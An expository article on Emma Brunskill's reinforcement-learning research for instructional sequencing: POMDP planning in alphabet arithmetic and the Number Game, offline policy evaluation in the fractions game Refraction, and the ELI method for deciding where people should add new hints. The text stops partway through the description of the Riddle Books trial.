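# Emma Brunskill's work on reinforcement learning for teaching and educational games

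## Teaching as a decision problem, and the first experiments with human learners

Instructional sequencing is the choice of what a student does next: another exercise, a worked example, a quiz, or a new topic. Teachers make this choice by judgement. Since the early 1960s researchers have also tried to compute it, and their usual tool is reinforcement learning (RL), which means learning from data which actions bring the most reward over a sequence of decisions. The problem is hard because an activity's benefit may come later, so a program that ranks activities by their immediate benefit will miss it. A lesson on equivalent fractions may not raise today's score but still make tomorrow's lesson on adding fractions possible. A quiz teaches little, but the result can spare a student ten minutes of explanation about something they already understand.

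RL describes such a problem with a few standard terms. The *state* is the situation at the moment of choice, here what the student knows. An *action* is a teaching activity. The *reward* is the number the designer wants to maximise, such as the number of skills learned or the negative of the minutes spent. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action from what the program has observed so far. An adaptive policy responds to what the student does, while a static policy gives every student the same sequence, as a textbook does. Researchers compare a new policy with a *baseline*, which may be a random order or an expert's order, and their choice of baseline strongly affects how good the new policy looks.

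A teaching program has to infer what a student knows from the student's answers, which can be misleading because students sometimes guess correctly or slip on things they know. This makes teaching a natural fit for the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of decisions in which the true state is hidden and has to be inferred. The program keeps a *belief*, a probability for each state the student could be in, and revises it after every activity. To do this, it needs a *learner model*, a mathematical account of how a student's knowledge changes with teaching and affects their answers. One of the simplest, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats each skill as either learned or unlearned and assigns fixed probabilities to learning it, guessing and slipping. Richard Smallwood wrote a dissertation in 1962 on decision processes for teaching machines, and Smallwood's results prompted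 the 1971 dissertation in which Edward Sondik worked out how to plan in POMDPs generally.

Researchers can learn a teaching policy offline, by building it from records of earlier students and then leaving it unchanged, or online, by updating it while live students use it. Online learning can find a good policy sooner, but it has to try uncertain activities on real students, and the designers must choose the algorithm before they have seen any data. Offline learning avoids those trials, but the records contain only the results of the teaching choices made for earlier students.

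Emma Brunskill, a computer scientist at Stanford and earlier at Carnegie Mellon, has worked on these problems with several teams, and a student or collaborator often led the study. According to Brunskill's Stanford home page, the goal is AI that learns from few samples to make good decisions, and education is one of the two applications that motivate it.

### Alphabet arithmetic

Many researchers had studied how tutoring software can track what a student knows, but far fewer had studied how to use that information to plan teaching. Anna Rafferty, Brunskill, Thomas Griffiths and Patrick Shafto took up the planning problem in *Faster teaching by POMDP planning* (2011), using a task small enough to model completely. In "alphabet arithmetic", each of the letters A to F stands for a different number from 0 to 5, and the student has to work out which is which from equations such as A + B = 1. There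 are 720 possible mappings.

The program has three activities to choose from. An example shows a complete equation. A quiz asks for the answer and says nothing about whether it was right. A question with feedback asks first and then reveals the answer. The parts of the POMDP translate into teaching terms like this:

| Part of the POMDP | In teaching | In alphabet arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the student knows | The mapping, or mix of mappings, the student has in mind |
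| Action | An activity with a particular item in it | Show "A + B = 1", or ask for A + C |
| Observation | The student's response | A number, or nothing after an example |
| Transition model | How an activity changes knowledge | Where the student's idea of the mapping moves after an equation |
| Observation model | How knowledge shows in answers | The answer follows from the mapping, apart from slips |
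| Cost (negative reward) | Expected time | 7.0 seconds for an example, 6.6 for a quiz, 12.0 for a question with feedback |

The times come from Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, who rebuilt the system with Rafferty's help and spelled out many of its details. Each action is penalized by the time it takes, so the best policy is the one that gets a student to the right mapping in the fewest expected seconds.

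Everything then depends on the learner model, and the team tried three, all with roots in the psychology of concept learning. (Across the field, learner models with a basis in psychological theory have tended to do better than purely statistical ones.)

In the *memoryless* model, the student holds one mapping at a time and changes it only when an equation contradicts it, switching to a mapping that fits that equation and ignoring earlier equations. In the *discrete model with memory*, the student also holds a single mapping, but a new mapping must also fit the last few activities (two in these experiments). In the *continuous* model, the student spreads probability over all 720 mappings and eliminates every mapping that an equation contradicts.

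Suppose the program shows A + B = 1 and then B + C = 3. Of the 96 mappings that fit the second equation, only 12 also fit the first. A memoryless student who has to change mappings at the second equation may choose any of the 96, so the chance that the new mapping also fits the first equation is one in eight. A student with memory chooses one of the 12. A continuous student ends up with probability spread over those 12.

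All three models include noise, in that students sometimes ignore new evidence or give an answer that does not match what they think. The team estimated how often each happens, and how long the activities take, from data on human control participants. The program planned during the lesson, but its learner model stayed fixed. This was offline learning in a fairly limited sense, because psychologists supplied the models' structure and the team used data only to fit a few numbers.

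### One update, step by step

The general rule for revising a belief $b$ after action $a$ and response $z$ is

$$b'(s') = \eta \, O(z \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The sum moves the belief forward according to the transition model $T$. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how likely the observed response is in that state, and $\eta$ rescales the result so the probabilities add up to one.

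In the memoryless model, if the program has no information about a student, each mapping starts with a probability of 1/720. Suppose the program then shows A + B = 1. One of these letters must be 0 and the other 1, which can happen in two ways, and the other four letters can take the remaining numbers in 24 ways, so 48 mappings fit. The chance that the student already held one of them was 48/720, or under 7%. A student who didn't should now switch to one of the 48, but in this model people ignore the evidence 15% of the time. There is therefore an 86% chance that the student now holds one of the 48, or about 1.8% for each. The other 672 mappings share the remaining 14%.

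Now the program quizzes the student on A + C, and the answer is 2. Of the 48 mappings, only those with A = 0, B = 1 and C = 2 produce that answer, and there are six of them. With the fitted 1.9% rate of random answers, the six together rise to about 91%, or 15% each. The quiz taught the student nothing, since the model assumes that quizzes leave knowledge unchanged, but the program has learned a great deal about the student. (For a question with feedback the program has to make the two revisions in the opposite order, because the student answers before seeing the solution.)

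With a belief in hand the program still has to pick an activity, and it does so by forward search. It samples a few items, pairs each with all three activity types, and scores every pair:

$$Q_d(b,a) = C(a) + \gamma \sum_{z} \Pr(z \mid b, a)\, V_{d-1}(b').$$

$C(a)$ is the activity's time, the sum runs over the responses the student might give, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later costs. $V_{d-1}(b')$ is the lowest cost the program can find from the resulting belief when it looks ahead one step fewer. In alphabet arithmetic, the program searched two activities ahead, then added a rough estimate of the remaining cost. This estimate was the probability that the student did not yet have the right mapping, multiplied by ten times the duration of the shortest activity. The shortest activity was a 6.6-second quiz, so the estimate could never exceed 66 seconds.

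An estimate this crude can change which action the search chooses. In a search that looks only one step ahead and ignores discounting, showing A + B = 1 raises the probability of the right mapping from 0.14% to 1.8%, which reduces the final penalty by about 1.1 seconds. An example takes only 0.4 seconds longer than a quiz, so the search would choose the example. If the equation were A + B = 5, which 144 mappings satisfy, the reduction would be about 0.3 seconds, and the search would choose a quiz that teaches nothing. A second step of lookahead and a wider choice of equations reduce this problem but do not remove it, and it occurs again in the replication.

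### The test with people

The team then tested the policies on human learners. After every three activities, participants took an assessment in which they had to give the number for each letter. Teaching ended when a participant got all six right. The control group received randomly chosen activities.

Rafferty and colleagues found that planning the activities as a POMDP could speed up learning relative to the baseline. But the memoryless model may describe human learners poorly. Brückner and Nioche later pointed out that simulated memoryless students often never learn the mapping, whereas most of the human participants did.

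Some of the gain may have come from simply dropping a slow activity. The planners never chose a question with feedback, which takes 12 seconds. The random control used it a third of the time, so its average activity lasted 8.5 seconds, compared with 7 for a plain example. The researchers evidently saw this problem, because they later added a second random baseline that used only quizzes and examples. A random order is also an easy baseline to beat.

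### The Number Game

*Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (2016), a longer account by the same four authors, added a second and harder task, the Number Game. The student has to discover a rule that picks out some of the numbers from 1 to 100, such as "multiples of 7", "multiples of 4, minus 1" or "between 64 and 83". The program shows a number and either says whether it belongs or asks the student to say. There were 6,412 possible rules, some far more plausible beforehand than others. To finish, a student had to classify ten numbers correctly, five that fit the rule and five that didn't. Purely random numbers frustrated the human learners, so the researchers changed the random baseline policies to draw half their numbers from those that fit the rule.

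They also added a more demanding baseline, maximum information gain. This policy uses the continuous learner model but looks only one step ahead, always showing the example that most reduces the student's uncertainty. In alphabet arithmetic, it would choose A + B = 1, which leaves 48 possible mappings, over an equation with the sum 5, which leaves 144. It never asks questions, so it cannot detect when a student has misunderstood. If a POMDP planner beats this policy, some of its advantage comes from looking further ahead or checking the student's understanding, not only from choosing good examples.

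Planned teaching sped up learning in both tasks, and the POMDP policies generally did better than the random ones. But no single POMDP policy beat the baselines on every task, so a designer could not have used these results to choose a learner model for a new subject.

### The replication

Brückner and Nioche repeated the simulations, running each of six policies fifty times with each of the three learner models as the student. They tested no people, so their results bear on the planning method but not on the findings from human learners.

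In alphabet arithmetic they reproduced the original pattern with one exception. The planners mostly brought a simulated student with memory, or a continuous one, to mastery in a median of 42 seconds, or six examples. Random teaching took about 110 seconds for the student with memory and 69 for the continuous one. But maximum information gain also took 42 seconds. In the Number Game the disagreements were larger, and the table lists the main ones in median simulated seconds to mastery.

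| Task | Simulated student | Policy | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet arithmetic | Memoryless | Memoryless planner | about 810 | about 320 |
| Multiples of 4, minus 1 | Memoryless | Memoryless planner | 260 | 480 |
| Multiples of 4, minus 1 | Memoryless | Planner with memory | 140 | 480 |
| Multiples of 4, minus 1 | Continuous | Planner with memory | 180 | 26 |
| Range 64 to 83 | Memoryless | Maximum information gain | 350 | 108 |
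| Range 64 to 83 | With memory | Maximum information gain | 230 | 12 |

The last two rows matter most. In the original simulations, the POMDP planners did far better than maximum information gain on the range 64 to 83. In the replication, it did about as well as they did, and the planners showed no clear advantage over it across the Number Game as a whole. They still beat the random policies overall. Differences in setup may explain some of the discrepancy between the two studies. Brückner and Nioche could reconstruct only 6,354 of the rules, and they dropped the three-second limit on computation that the original team had needed for live participants. Even so, the case for planning several steps ahead, rather than just showing well-chosen examples, looks weaker after the replication.

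Brückner and Nioche also counted how often a simulated student never reached mastery. In alphabet arithmetic, the continuous planner failed with 96% of memoryless students, while random teaching failed with 50%, so a planner with the wrong learner model can be worse than no planner. The planner assumed that students never forget. After a dozen activities, its belief about a student was far from the student's actual state, and from then on it chose only quizzes, which were the quickest activity but taught nothing. The students' answers in assessments would have exposed the mistake, but the design used them only to decide when to stop.

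### From laboratory puzzles to a classroom

The letter values taught in alphabet arithmetic, such as A is 0 and B is 1, have no use outside the experiment. The two tasks suited the method because the researchers could list every hypothesis a student might hold and say exactly which equations or numbers ruled it out. No such list exists for fractions or reading. The planner also looked only two activities ahead in alphabet arithmetic and at most three in the Number Game, so these experiments provide little evidence about planning a term's work.

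The experiments also did not compare the planner with a human teacher. In *Modeling Intuitive Teaching as Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Popp and Gureckis compared people's teaching choices with the optimal POMDP solution in a simple collaborative game. But they wanted to understand how people teach, not whether a human teacher's students would learn faster than the planner's.

Researchers still use the POMDP framing, and some recent work meets these objections better than other work. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, use it to decide which topic a language-model tutor should take up next, but they trained and tested their policy on simulated students. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran their study in schools. Their learner model describes a student by starting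 performance, ceiling and speed of learning rather than with a list of hypotheses. It infers these partly from how the student talks to a chatbot. The policy then chooses one of four difficulty levels for the next programming problem.

In a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools, they randomly assigned each student to this policy or to a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Both groups had the same chatbot. Among the 770 students in the analysis, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken at the end of the course without AI help. The course taught real material, and a sensible teacher might have chosen the fixed sequence.

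## Refraction: choosing a policy from old data before students meet it

A child playing an online game at home may quit because the puzzles are too hard, too easy or dull, and nobody can model this behavior as completely as alphabet arithmetic. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, therefore looked for a way to choose a teaching policy without trusting any one learner model. They used records of players who had received the game's topics in random order to build a range of candidate policies and estimate how well each would do before any new player encountered it. Estimating how well a new policy would do from data collected under a different one is called *offline policy evaluation*.

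Travis Mandel led the study as a doctoral student at the University of Washington, whose Center for Game Science had made the game. Brunskill and Zoran Popović, who was also at the center, jointly supervised Mandel's dissertation.

### The game and the choice

Refraction is a puzzle game about fractions. The player splits laser beams and steers them across a board so that each spaceship receives the right amount of power. To make 1/9, for instance, the player splits a beam into thirds, then splits one of those into thirds again. More than 500,000 people had played the game. Many online players quit early, especially on children's sites, so the team worked on the game's opening.

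After two introductory levels, the game could teach seven "concepts", each a set of two to four levels. In the designers' order, they were spatial reasoning, halves, fourths, thirds, ninths, sixths, and puzzles whose starting beam is not a whole unit. The designers had chosen this order by intuition about what would keep players engaged, and had playtested it heavily. A policy chose six of the seven concepts in sequence, without repeats, and a test level followed the sixth. The tutorial on a game mechanic had to come before the advanced levels that used it. These rules allow 560 fixed orders.

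The reward was one point for each concept completed after the first, up to five, and the last point also required finishing the test level. The first concept earned nothing, partly because many players leave early for reasons that no ordering can change, such as disliking this kind of game. It was also excluded because players can get through most levels by trial and error, so finishing a single concept is weak evidence of learning.

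At each choice, the program could use 4,500 features of the player's history, 180 for each of 25 levels. Some were simple, such as the number of moves or the time spent. Others measured the shape of the path a playthrough took from one arrangement of the board to the next. Some of the 4,500 were surely irrelevant to what the player should do next, but nobody knew which.

### Why a better model can give a worse policy

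A policy chooses actions based on a *representation*, a summary of the student's history. The team could pick a few features by hand or compress all 4,500 automatically. If they then fitted a POMDP, they also had to choose the number of hidden states.

Researchers often compare models by *likelihood*, the probability that a fitted model gives to the data. A model with a high likelihood predicts the data well, but it gets equal credit for predicting details that don't affect the next decision. Mandel and colleagues give the example of a tea-making robot. A model could score well by tracking the exact temperature of lukewarm water, even though the robot only needs to detect whether the water has reached 100°C.

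In Refraction, the likelihood also kept rising as the team increased the number of hidden states from 5 to 20, even on records they had held back from fitting. But the estimated reward of the resulting policies peaked sharply at 10 states and then fell. The larger models predicted new players' behaviour better, so overfitting cannot explain why they led to weaker policies.

Another shortcut is to have each model predict the reward of its own best policy and pick the model with the highest prediction. Mandel (2017), in *Better Education Through Improved Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small counterexample with three decisions and a model that tracks only the last action. Even with unlimited data, that model predicts a reward of −2/3 for a policy that earns −1. The correct model accurately predicts −0.7 for the best policy, but because −2/3 is higher, a researcher using this rule would choose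 the wrong model. The error arises because the wrong model averages the rewards of students who reached the same state by different routes.

### Scoring a policy from other players' records

Mandel and colleagues instead used *importance sampling*, which reweights past records by how likely the new policy was to make the same choices. Among players who received concepts at random, some happened to get what the new policy would have given them, and their results can stand in for the results of players under that policy. With $m$ recorded players and up to $T$ choices each, the estimate is

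$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[ \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_{i,k} \mid h_{i,k})}{\pi_0(a_{i,k} \mid h_{i,k})} \right] r_{i,t}.$$

Here $a_{i,k}$ is the concept that player $i$ received at choice $k$, $h_{i,k}$ is the player's history up to that point, and $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that followed choice $t$. The new policy is $\pi$, and the policy that produced the records is $\pi_0$. The product in brackets is the *importance weight*.

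Suppose 16 players first receive concept A or B at random, and those who finish it then receive C or D at random. The new policy always gives A and then C. For simplicity, each completed concept earns one point.

Eight players got A, and six of them finished it. The new policy gives A with probability 1 and the old one gave it with probability 1/2, so each of these players has a weight of 2, while the players who got B have a weight of 0. The first step contributes 6 × 2 / 16 = 0.75. Of the six who went on, three got C and two of those finished it. The players who got C now have a weight of 2 × 2 = 4, so the second step contributes 2 × 4 / 16 = 0.5. The estimate for the new policy is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 concepts per player. The same calculation works for an adaptive policy, since the program can look up what the policy would have chosen for each player, given that player's record.

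A simpler version of importance sampling multiplies each player's total reward by the weight for the whole sequence, which adds needless noise. If chance had given C to four of the six players instead of three, this version would have given an estimate of 4 × 4 / 16 = 1 point per player for concept A, as though nobody ever quit during it. The step-by-step formula would still have given 0.75, because a later choice cannot change an earlier reward.

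Both versions are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over many possible sets of records. This holds only if the old policy had some chance of making every choice the new one might make, which is why data from random ordering is so useful. The team had about six weeks of such data from BrainPOP, an educational website for schoolchildren, where 11,300 players reached the first choice.

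The team also had to avoid rewarding policies that only fitted the quirks of those six weeks. They divided the records into five consecutive periods and scored each policy on periods they had not used to build it. They did this because the mix of players changes over time, for example when a school holiday in one region keeps some of them away. The usual random split would have put holiday players in both the records used to build a policy and those used to score it. The team also subtracted the score of random ordering in the same period, so that a policy would not look good just because that period's players were unusually persistent.

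### From 4,500 features to two

The best candidate used a new way of compressing the features. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method, finds the few combinations of features that vary most from player to player. But with thousands of irrelevant features, the largest variation may have nothing to do with quitting. A neural network can learn features that predict quitting, but these tend to overlap heavily, which wastes space in a small model.

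The team combined PCA with a neural network in a method they called PCA-NN. They first trained a network with 100 hidden units to predict how much longer a player would continue. Because PCA preserves whatever varies most, they then multiplied each unit's output by the strength of its connection to the prediction, so that the units that mattered most also varied most. They applied PCA to the 100 scaled outputs and kept two or three uncorrelated features.

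These features became the observations of a POMDP. As a shortcut, its planner assumed that the hidden state would be known after the next action. Unlike the planner in alphabet arithmetic, it therefore never chose an activity just to find out more about the student.

The team scored two dozen candidates offline, along with the random and expert orders. The clear winner used two PCA-NN features and ten hidden states. Two features picked by hand did better than plain PCA but worse than PCA-NN. The designers' order scored below random. A simple linear policy trained to maximise the importance sampling estimate directly also did badly on new periods.

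### The test with 2,000 players

Mandel and colleagues then ran four policies side by side in the live game until each had 500 players.

| Condition | What players received | Average reward compared with random order |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any permitted concept at each choice | – |
| Expert | The designers' order | Slightly lower, p = 0.389 |
| Best static | One fixed order derived from the adaptive policy | Higher, but p = 0.112 |
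| Adaptive | Concepts chosen from the player's history | Higher, p = 0.002 |

The adaptive policy also beat the expert order (p < 0.0001). Its average reward was 32% higher than that of the two baselines, a difference of 0.38 concepts, or roughly one extra level. These figures imply averages of about 1.2 points out of five for the baselines and 1.6 for the adaptive policy, so most players still left long before the end.

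The team used offline scores to choose the best of many candidates. Because results varied so much between periods, they then deployed the version with the largest advantage over random in its own test period. Taking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky ones, so the offline estimate was probably too high. The live result doesn't have this bias because it came from new players. All four live averages fell inside the offline 95% intervals, although those intervals were wide.

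The adaptive policy achieved its 32% result without a strong competitor. It beat an order that professional designers had tested at length, but that order did no better than a random one, which had been an easy baseline to beat in the alphabet experiments.

### Adapting, or just a better order?

The team included a static condition to separate the two possibilities. They derived its fixed order by running the adaptive policy over the old records and taking its most common permitted choice at each step. The order was halves, thirds, spatial reasoning, non-unit beams, ninths and sixths, with fourths left out. If this order had done as well as the adaptive policy, responding to individual players would have added nothing.

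Only the adaptive policy differed significantly from random, but that does not show that it differed from the static one. Neither the main text of the 2014 paper nor the chapter of Mandel's dissertation that reprints the study includes a direct test. The published z-scores against random are 3.18 for the adaptive policy and 1.59 for the static one. Since all the groups were the same size and both comparisons used the same random group, the difference between these scores, about 1.6, is a rough estimate of the z-score a direct test would have given. That corresponds to a p-value near 0.11, so the benefit of adapting is plausible but unproven.

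Although the adaptive policy had 4,500 inputs, it only assigned players to one of two fixed orders, in roughly equal numbers, depending on how they did in the introduction. Players who did well apparently went on to halves, which involve mathematics, and those who did poorly went on to spatial reasoning, which does not, though the team found this hard to confirm precisely. The static condition started everyone on halves. No condition gave everyone the policy's other order, so that order may have been better for all players, and matching players to orders may have played no part. The designers' order also began with spatial reasoning and did badly, but it differed after that.

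The reward that Mandel and colleagues call "achievement-based" counts completed levels, and they gave no separate test of fractions, which leaves open what the players gained. They explain that players could quit whenever they liked, so the team could not expect them to stay for a final exam. They also argue that students cannot learn from a game they have abandoned, and that completing a set of levels takes some mastery of its concept.

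This is a reasonable case for measuring engagement, but completion still doesn't measure learning. The team ignored the first concept because players can finish most levels by trial and error, and that applies to later concepts too. Maximising completion also rewards a policy for delaying or dropping whatever makes players quit, even though the hardest material may be what they most need to practise. In the live test, the adaptive policy kept children playing through more fractions puzzles, but it would take a test outside the game to find out whether they knew more about fractions afterwards.

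### Noise, and picking the wrong policy

Importance sampling suited Refraction partly because the game offered only six choices. Even so, with 11,300 players spread over 560 orders, each order had an average of about 20 players before anyone quit. Each further choice leaves fewer matching records and increases their weights, so a few players can determine the whole estimate.

Mandel and colleagues knew of a less noisy variant, *weighted* importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of players. Suppose chance had given concept A to ten of the 16 players in the example above, and eight of those ten had finished it. The ordinary estimate for the first step would be 8 × 2 / 16 = 1, which is too high. The weights add up to 20, so the weighted estimate is 16 / 20 = 0.8, the true completion rate in that group. But the weighted estimate is biased. With a single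 record, the weight cancels out, so the estimate reflects the old policy instead of the new one. The team considered this bias unacceptable when the stakes were high.

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, argued instead that a little bias is worth accepting if it removes a lot of variance, because an estimator's mean squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. Their method, MAGIC, brings back the learner model in a limited role. It uses weighted importance sampling for the early part of a sequence and the model's predictions for the rest. It repeats this with several cut-off points and blends the results to minimise the estimated error. The model also reduces the variance of the importance sampling part, which only has to correct the model's mistakes. In simulations, all on small, artificial problems, the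 error was often orders of magnitude lower than with earlier methods. MAGIC beat every alternative on a problem with hidden information only at the start, which resembles a tutor's initial uncertainty about what a new student knows.

Estimating one policy's performance more accurately does not guarantee choosing the better of two policies. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) showed in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* that importance sampling can pick the worse policy more than half the time. They call such a selection method unfair, though the term does not refer to discrimination here.

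Their simplest example has one decision, in which one action always gives a reward of 0.1 and another always gives 1. The old policy chose the poor action 90% of the time, and the new policy always chooses the good one. A single record has a 90% chance of showing the poor action, in which case the new policy scores 0, the old one scores 0.1, and the researcher keeps the old one. In the other 10% of cases, the new policy's reward of 1 is divided by the old policy's 0.1 probability of choosing the good action, giving a score of 10. The new policy's average score is 1, which is correct, but the researcher has only one set of records, and it usually leads to the wrong choice. More records help, but the problem can occur at any sample size if the old policy tries the good action rarely enough.

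Doroudi and colleagues found that this skew favors two kinds of policy. One is the short-sighted policy, which collects small rewards early. In a simulation with 1,000 records of 200 steps each, ordinary importance sampling ranked such a policy above a much better long-term one about 60% of the time. Weighted importance sampling, which is meant to reduce noise, made this mistake about 95% of the time.

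The other kind is the policy that does well in short sequences, because long ones multiply together many ratios that are mostly below one. In one example, the better policy earned about 40 points and the worse about 1.4, but their typical estimates were 0.01 and 0.98. Doroudi and colleagues say this could do harm in educational games, since a bad policy may itself cause students to leave early. As a partial remedy, they proposed scoring sequences of each length separately and combining the results.

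They also derived a condition under which choosing the higher estimate is guaranteed to be fair:

$$w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2 \le |\Delta| \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\ln 2}}.$$

For each policy, $w$ is the largest possible importance weight and $V$ is the largest possible reward. $\Delta$ is the true difference between the policies, and $n$ is the number of records. Suppose two fixed Refraction orders differ by 0.38 concepts and, for simplicity, that random play produces all 560 orders equally often. Each policy then has a maximum weight of 560 and a maximum reward of 5, so the guarantee would require about 75 million players. Doroudi and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is far stricter than necessary. It also applies to the version of importance sampling that weights whole sequences, not the step-by-step version used for Refraction.

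Blended estimators such as MAGIC can be unfair in the same sense, because both of the estimators they combine can be. A live trial with a decent baseline shows when a policy that scored well offline is bad, but not when a good policy scored badly and was never deployed. The 2,000-player test could not have shown whether one of the candidates that Mandel and colleagues passed over would have kept players going longer than the one they deployed.

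## Deciding where people should add new hints and lessons

Every candidate policy for Refraction chose among levels that the designers had already written. If none of those levels suits a player who is stuck, even the best policy can only offer the least bad one. Someone has to write new material, and in most projects the experts also decide where it should go. To do that well, they need to know the subject, understand the learning algorithm and find patterns in a large amount of student data.

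Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Where to Add Actions in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, proposed letting the teaching program choose where people should add new hints and lessons. The program teaches with the actions it has. Occasionally it picks a state, and a person writes a new action for it, such as a hint for students who have made a particular mistake.

Earlier researchers had mostly asked experts for other kinds of help. In imitation learning, the program requests demonstrations because its goal is to copy the expert. Jeffery Clouse's 1996 method requested advice on which of a few existing actions to take when the program was most uncertain. That rule is sensible for advice, but it works poorly for new content because a program that has barely tried its three hints for a problem may already have an excellent one, and a fourth would only add to the testing.

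### Expected Local Improvement

The team's method, Expected Local Improvement (ELI), gives every state a score and requests a new action for the state with the highest one. Let $V(s \mid A_s)$ be the value of state $s$, meaning the total reward the program can expect from there on if it makes the best use of its current actions $A_s$. If a person writing for this state would produce action $x$ with probability density $p_s(x)$, the expected gain is

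$$\int \big(V(s \mid A_s \cup \{x\}) - V(s \mid A_s)\big)\, p_s(x)\, dx.$$

A bad action contributes zero, because the best policy simply doesn't use it.

The gain is "local" because it concerns the value of one state, not the reward for the whole course. Choosing each addition to maximise the overall reward can get stuck. Suppose a new hint would lead students to a topic that has no good exercises yet. The hint would add nothing to the overall reward, so nobody would write it. Few students would reach the topic, so nobody would write the exercises either. ELI puts the exercises first because they improve the value of their own state, and the hint is then worth writing.

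Nobody knows in advance what a person will write, so the program can't calculate this integral. ELI replaces it with an upper bound by assuming that any improvement will be the largest one possible:

$$\big(V_{\max}(s) - V(s \mid A_s)\big) \times \Pr(\text{the new action beats the best so far}).$$

$V_{\max}(s)$ is the value the state would have if the new action always led to the best outcome. The method assumes that every possible outcome and its reward are known, so the program has to learn only how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

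The probability of an improvement comes from counting. ELI starts as though it had already seen one action better than the current best and one worse. None of the $|A_s|$ real actions beats the best of them, so the estimated chance that the next one will is 1 in $|A_s| + 2$. (If the actions were independent draws of varying quality, the exact chance would be 1 in $|A_s| + 1$, since each would be equally likely to be the best.) The score is therefore

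$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{V_{\max}(s) - \hat{V}(s \mid A_s)}{|A_s| + 2}.$$

$\hat{V}$ is an estimate of the state's current value, and ELI deliberately makes it too high. This shrinks the gap that the previous step exaggerated, but the two steps handle different kinds of uncertainty. The previous step overestimates the next action when people have written few for a state, because only another addition will show what they can come up with. The high $\hat{V}$ overestimates existing actions that the program has rarely tried, which sends writers to other states while ordinary teaching shows how good those actions are. It also steers writers away from states that students almost never reach, since the program has little data on the actions there.

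Suppose one state has 1 action and a gap of 6, and another has 4 actions and a gap of 9. The first scores 6/3 = 2 and the second 9/6 = 1.5, so the writer works on the first, although the second has more room for improvement. If the new hint is no better than the old one, the first state has 2 actions and the same gap, so its score falls to 6/4 = 1.5, level with the second. If another new hint fails, the score falls to 6/5 = 1.2, and the writer moves to the second state. The writer would also move if the first new hint cut the gap to 3, because the first state's score would drop to 3/4 = 0.75.

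The ELI formula leaves out how much the hints for a state vary in quality, which Mandel and colleagues say should matter. If hints for two states are equally good on average but vary more for one of them, a writer has a better chance of producing an outstanding hint there. ELI still gives both states the same score whenever their gaps and numbers of actions match.

The team proved that ELI is "non-starving", meaning it never permanently neglects a state where new actions could make a real difference. As actions are added without limit, the best available policy comes within a small margin of the best possible one. The proof assumes that a finite number of actions per state captures nearly all the possible improvement, and that the program's prior probabilities are compatible with the true environment. It also requires each state to have two outcomes that lead to the same next state but bring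 different rewards. ELI could abandon a state only if $\hat{V}$ rose all the way to $V_{\max}$, which would require the program to completely rule out the worse of those two outcomes for some action, and this has probability zero. The team acknowledges that the guarantee is weak, because occasionally choosing a state at random would provide it too. It also sets no limit on how many additions the program will need.

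### Simulated writers

Mandel and colleagues tested ELI on three standard problems, none of them educational, with simulated people adding the actions. Each state began with one action, and a new one arrived every 20 episodes, usually drawn at random from all possible actions. The team averaged results over 1,000 runs and compared ELI with two baselines. One chose a state at random from those already visited, and the other favored the most visited states.

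| Task | States | Possible actions per state | Possible outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverswim, a chain of states | 6 | 2 | 5 | ELI beat both baselines, and visit frequency did worse than random |
| Marblemaze, a grid with pits | 36 | 4 | 5 | ELI beat random by a very large margin |
| Large Action Task, matching a hidden string of 20 bits | 13 | 1,048,576 | 273 | ELI clearly beat random, and visit frequency also did better than random |

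Many designers would probably add new actions to the most visited states by instinct. This usually worked well in the Large Action Task, where a state can almost always be improved further. It failed in Riverswim because the most visited states already had the best actions they could get.

The team also tried several ways of calculating the optimistic $\hat{V}$, and two did badly on some tasks. Both use the highest value within a margin of error that shrinks as the program tries an action more often. While the margin is wide, a barely tested action could still be perfect, so the gap is zero and the program won't send a writer to that state ahead of one with a positive gap. One version, ELI-MBIE, did slightly better than standard ELI in Riverswim but poorly in the Large Action Task, because its margin grows with the number of possible outcomes. Under its formula, the gap stays at zero until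 the program has tried each action 4 times with 5 outcomes, or 97 times with 273. A 500-episode run of the Large Action Task allows at most 2,500 trials across 13 states. The other version, ELI-UCRL, did worse than the baselines even in Riverswim, where its formula requires more than 50 trials per action by the 500th episode.

Standard ELI instead draws ten plausible values from the program's current probability estimates and keeps the highest. It still did well when the team rewrote Marblemaze with 96 outcomes, although its lead over random selection shrank. A simpler variant, ELI-Limit, assumes the next action will always be an improvement and moves on when a state reaches a fixed number of actions. It did worse than standard ELI in Riverswim and Marblemaze.

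In two more tests on the Large Action Task, the team changed the simulated writers. In one test, the writers improved over time, producing an action as good as the best so far half of the time and a better one the other half. ELI still beat both baselines, even though its formula assumes that writers don't change. In the other test, the writers were poor, and were less likely to produce an action the better it was. A policy that chose at random got worse as their actions were added, but a learning program using ELI did very well because it could stop using the many bad actions and keep the rare good one. In a real game, though, the program would have to give students bad hints to find out which ones were bad.

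The tests involved no real writers or students, and the baselines did not include an expert choosing where to write, which is the practice ELI is meant to replace. The paper also leaves open when people should add actions, how much freedom they should have in writing them, and what a program should show to help them write good ones.

### Hints for Riddle Books

Mandel tried to answer some of these questions with a live trial, reported in the 2017 dissertation. The trial used Riddle Books, a game in which students build a diagram of a maths word problem and then turn it into an equation. Students who are stuck can press a button for a generic hint. Two experienced maths or general teachers wrote better hints, working from the problem, the diagrams that students most often got stuck on, and a correct diagram. ELI chose the situations they wrote for in one condition, and the situations were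 chosen at random in another. A control group kept the original hints. The writers did not know which condition each request came from.

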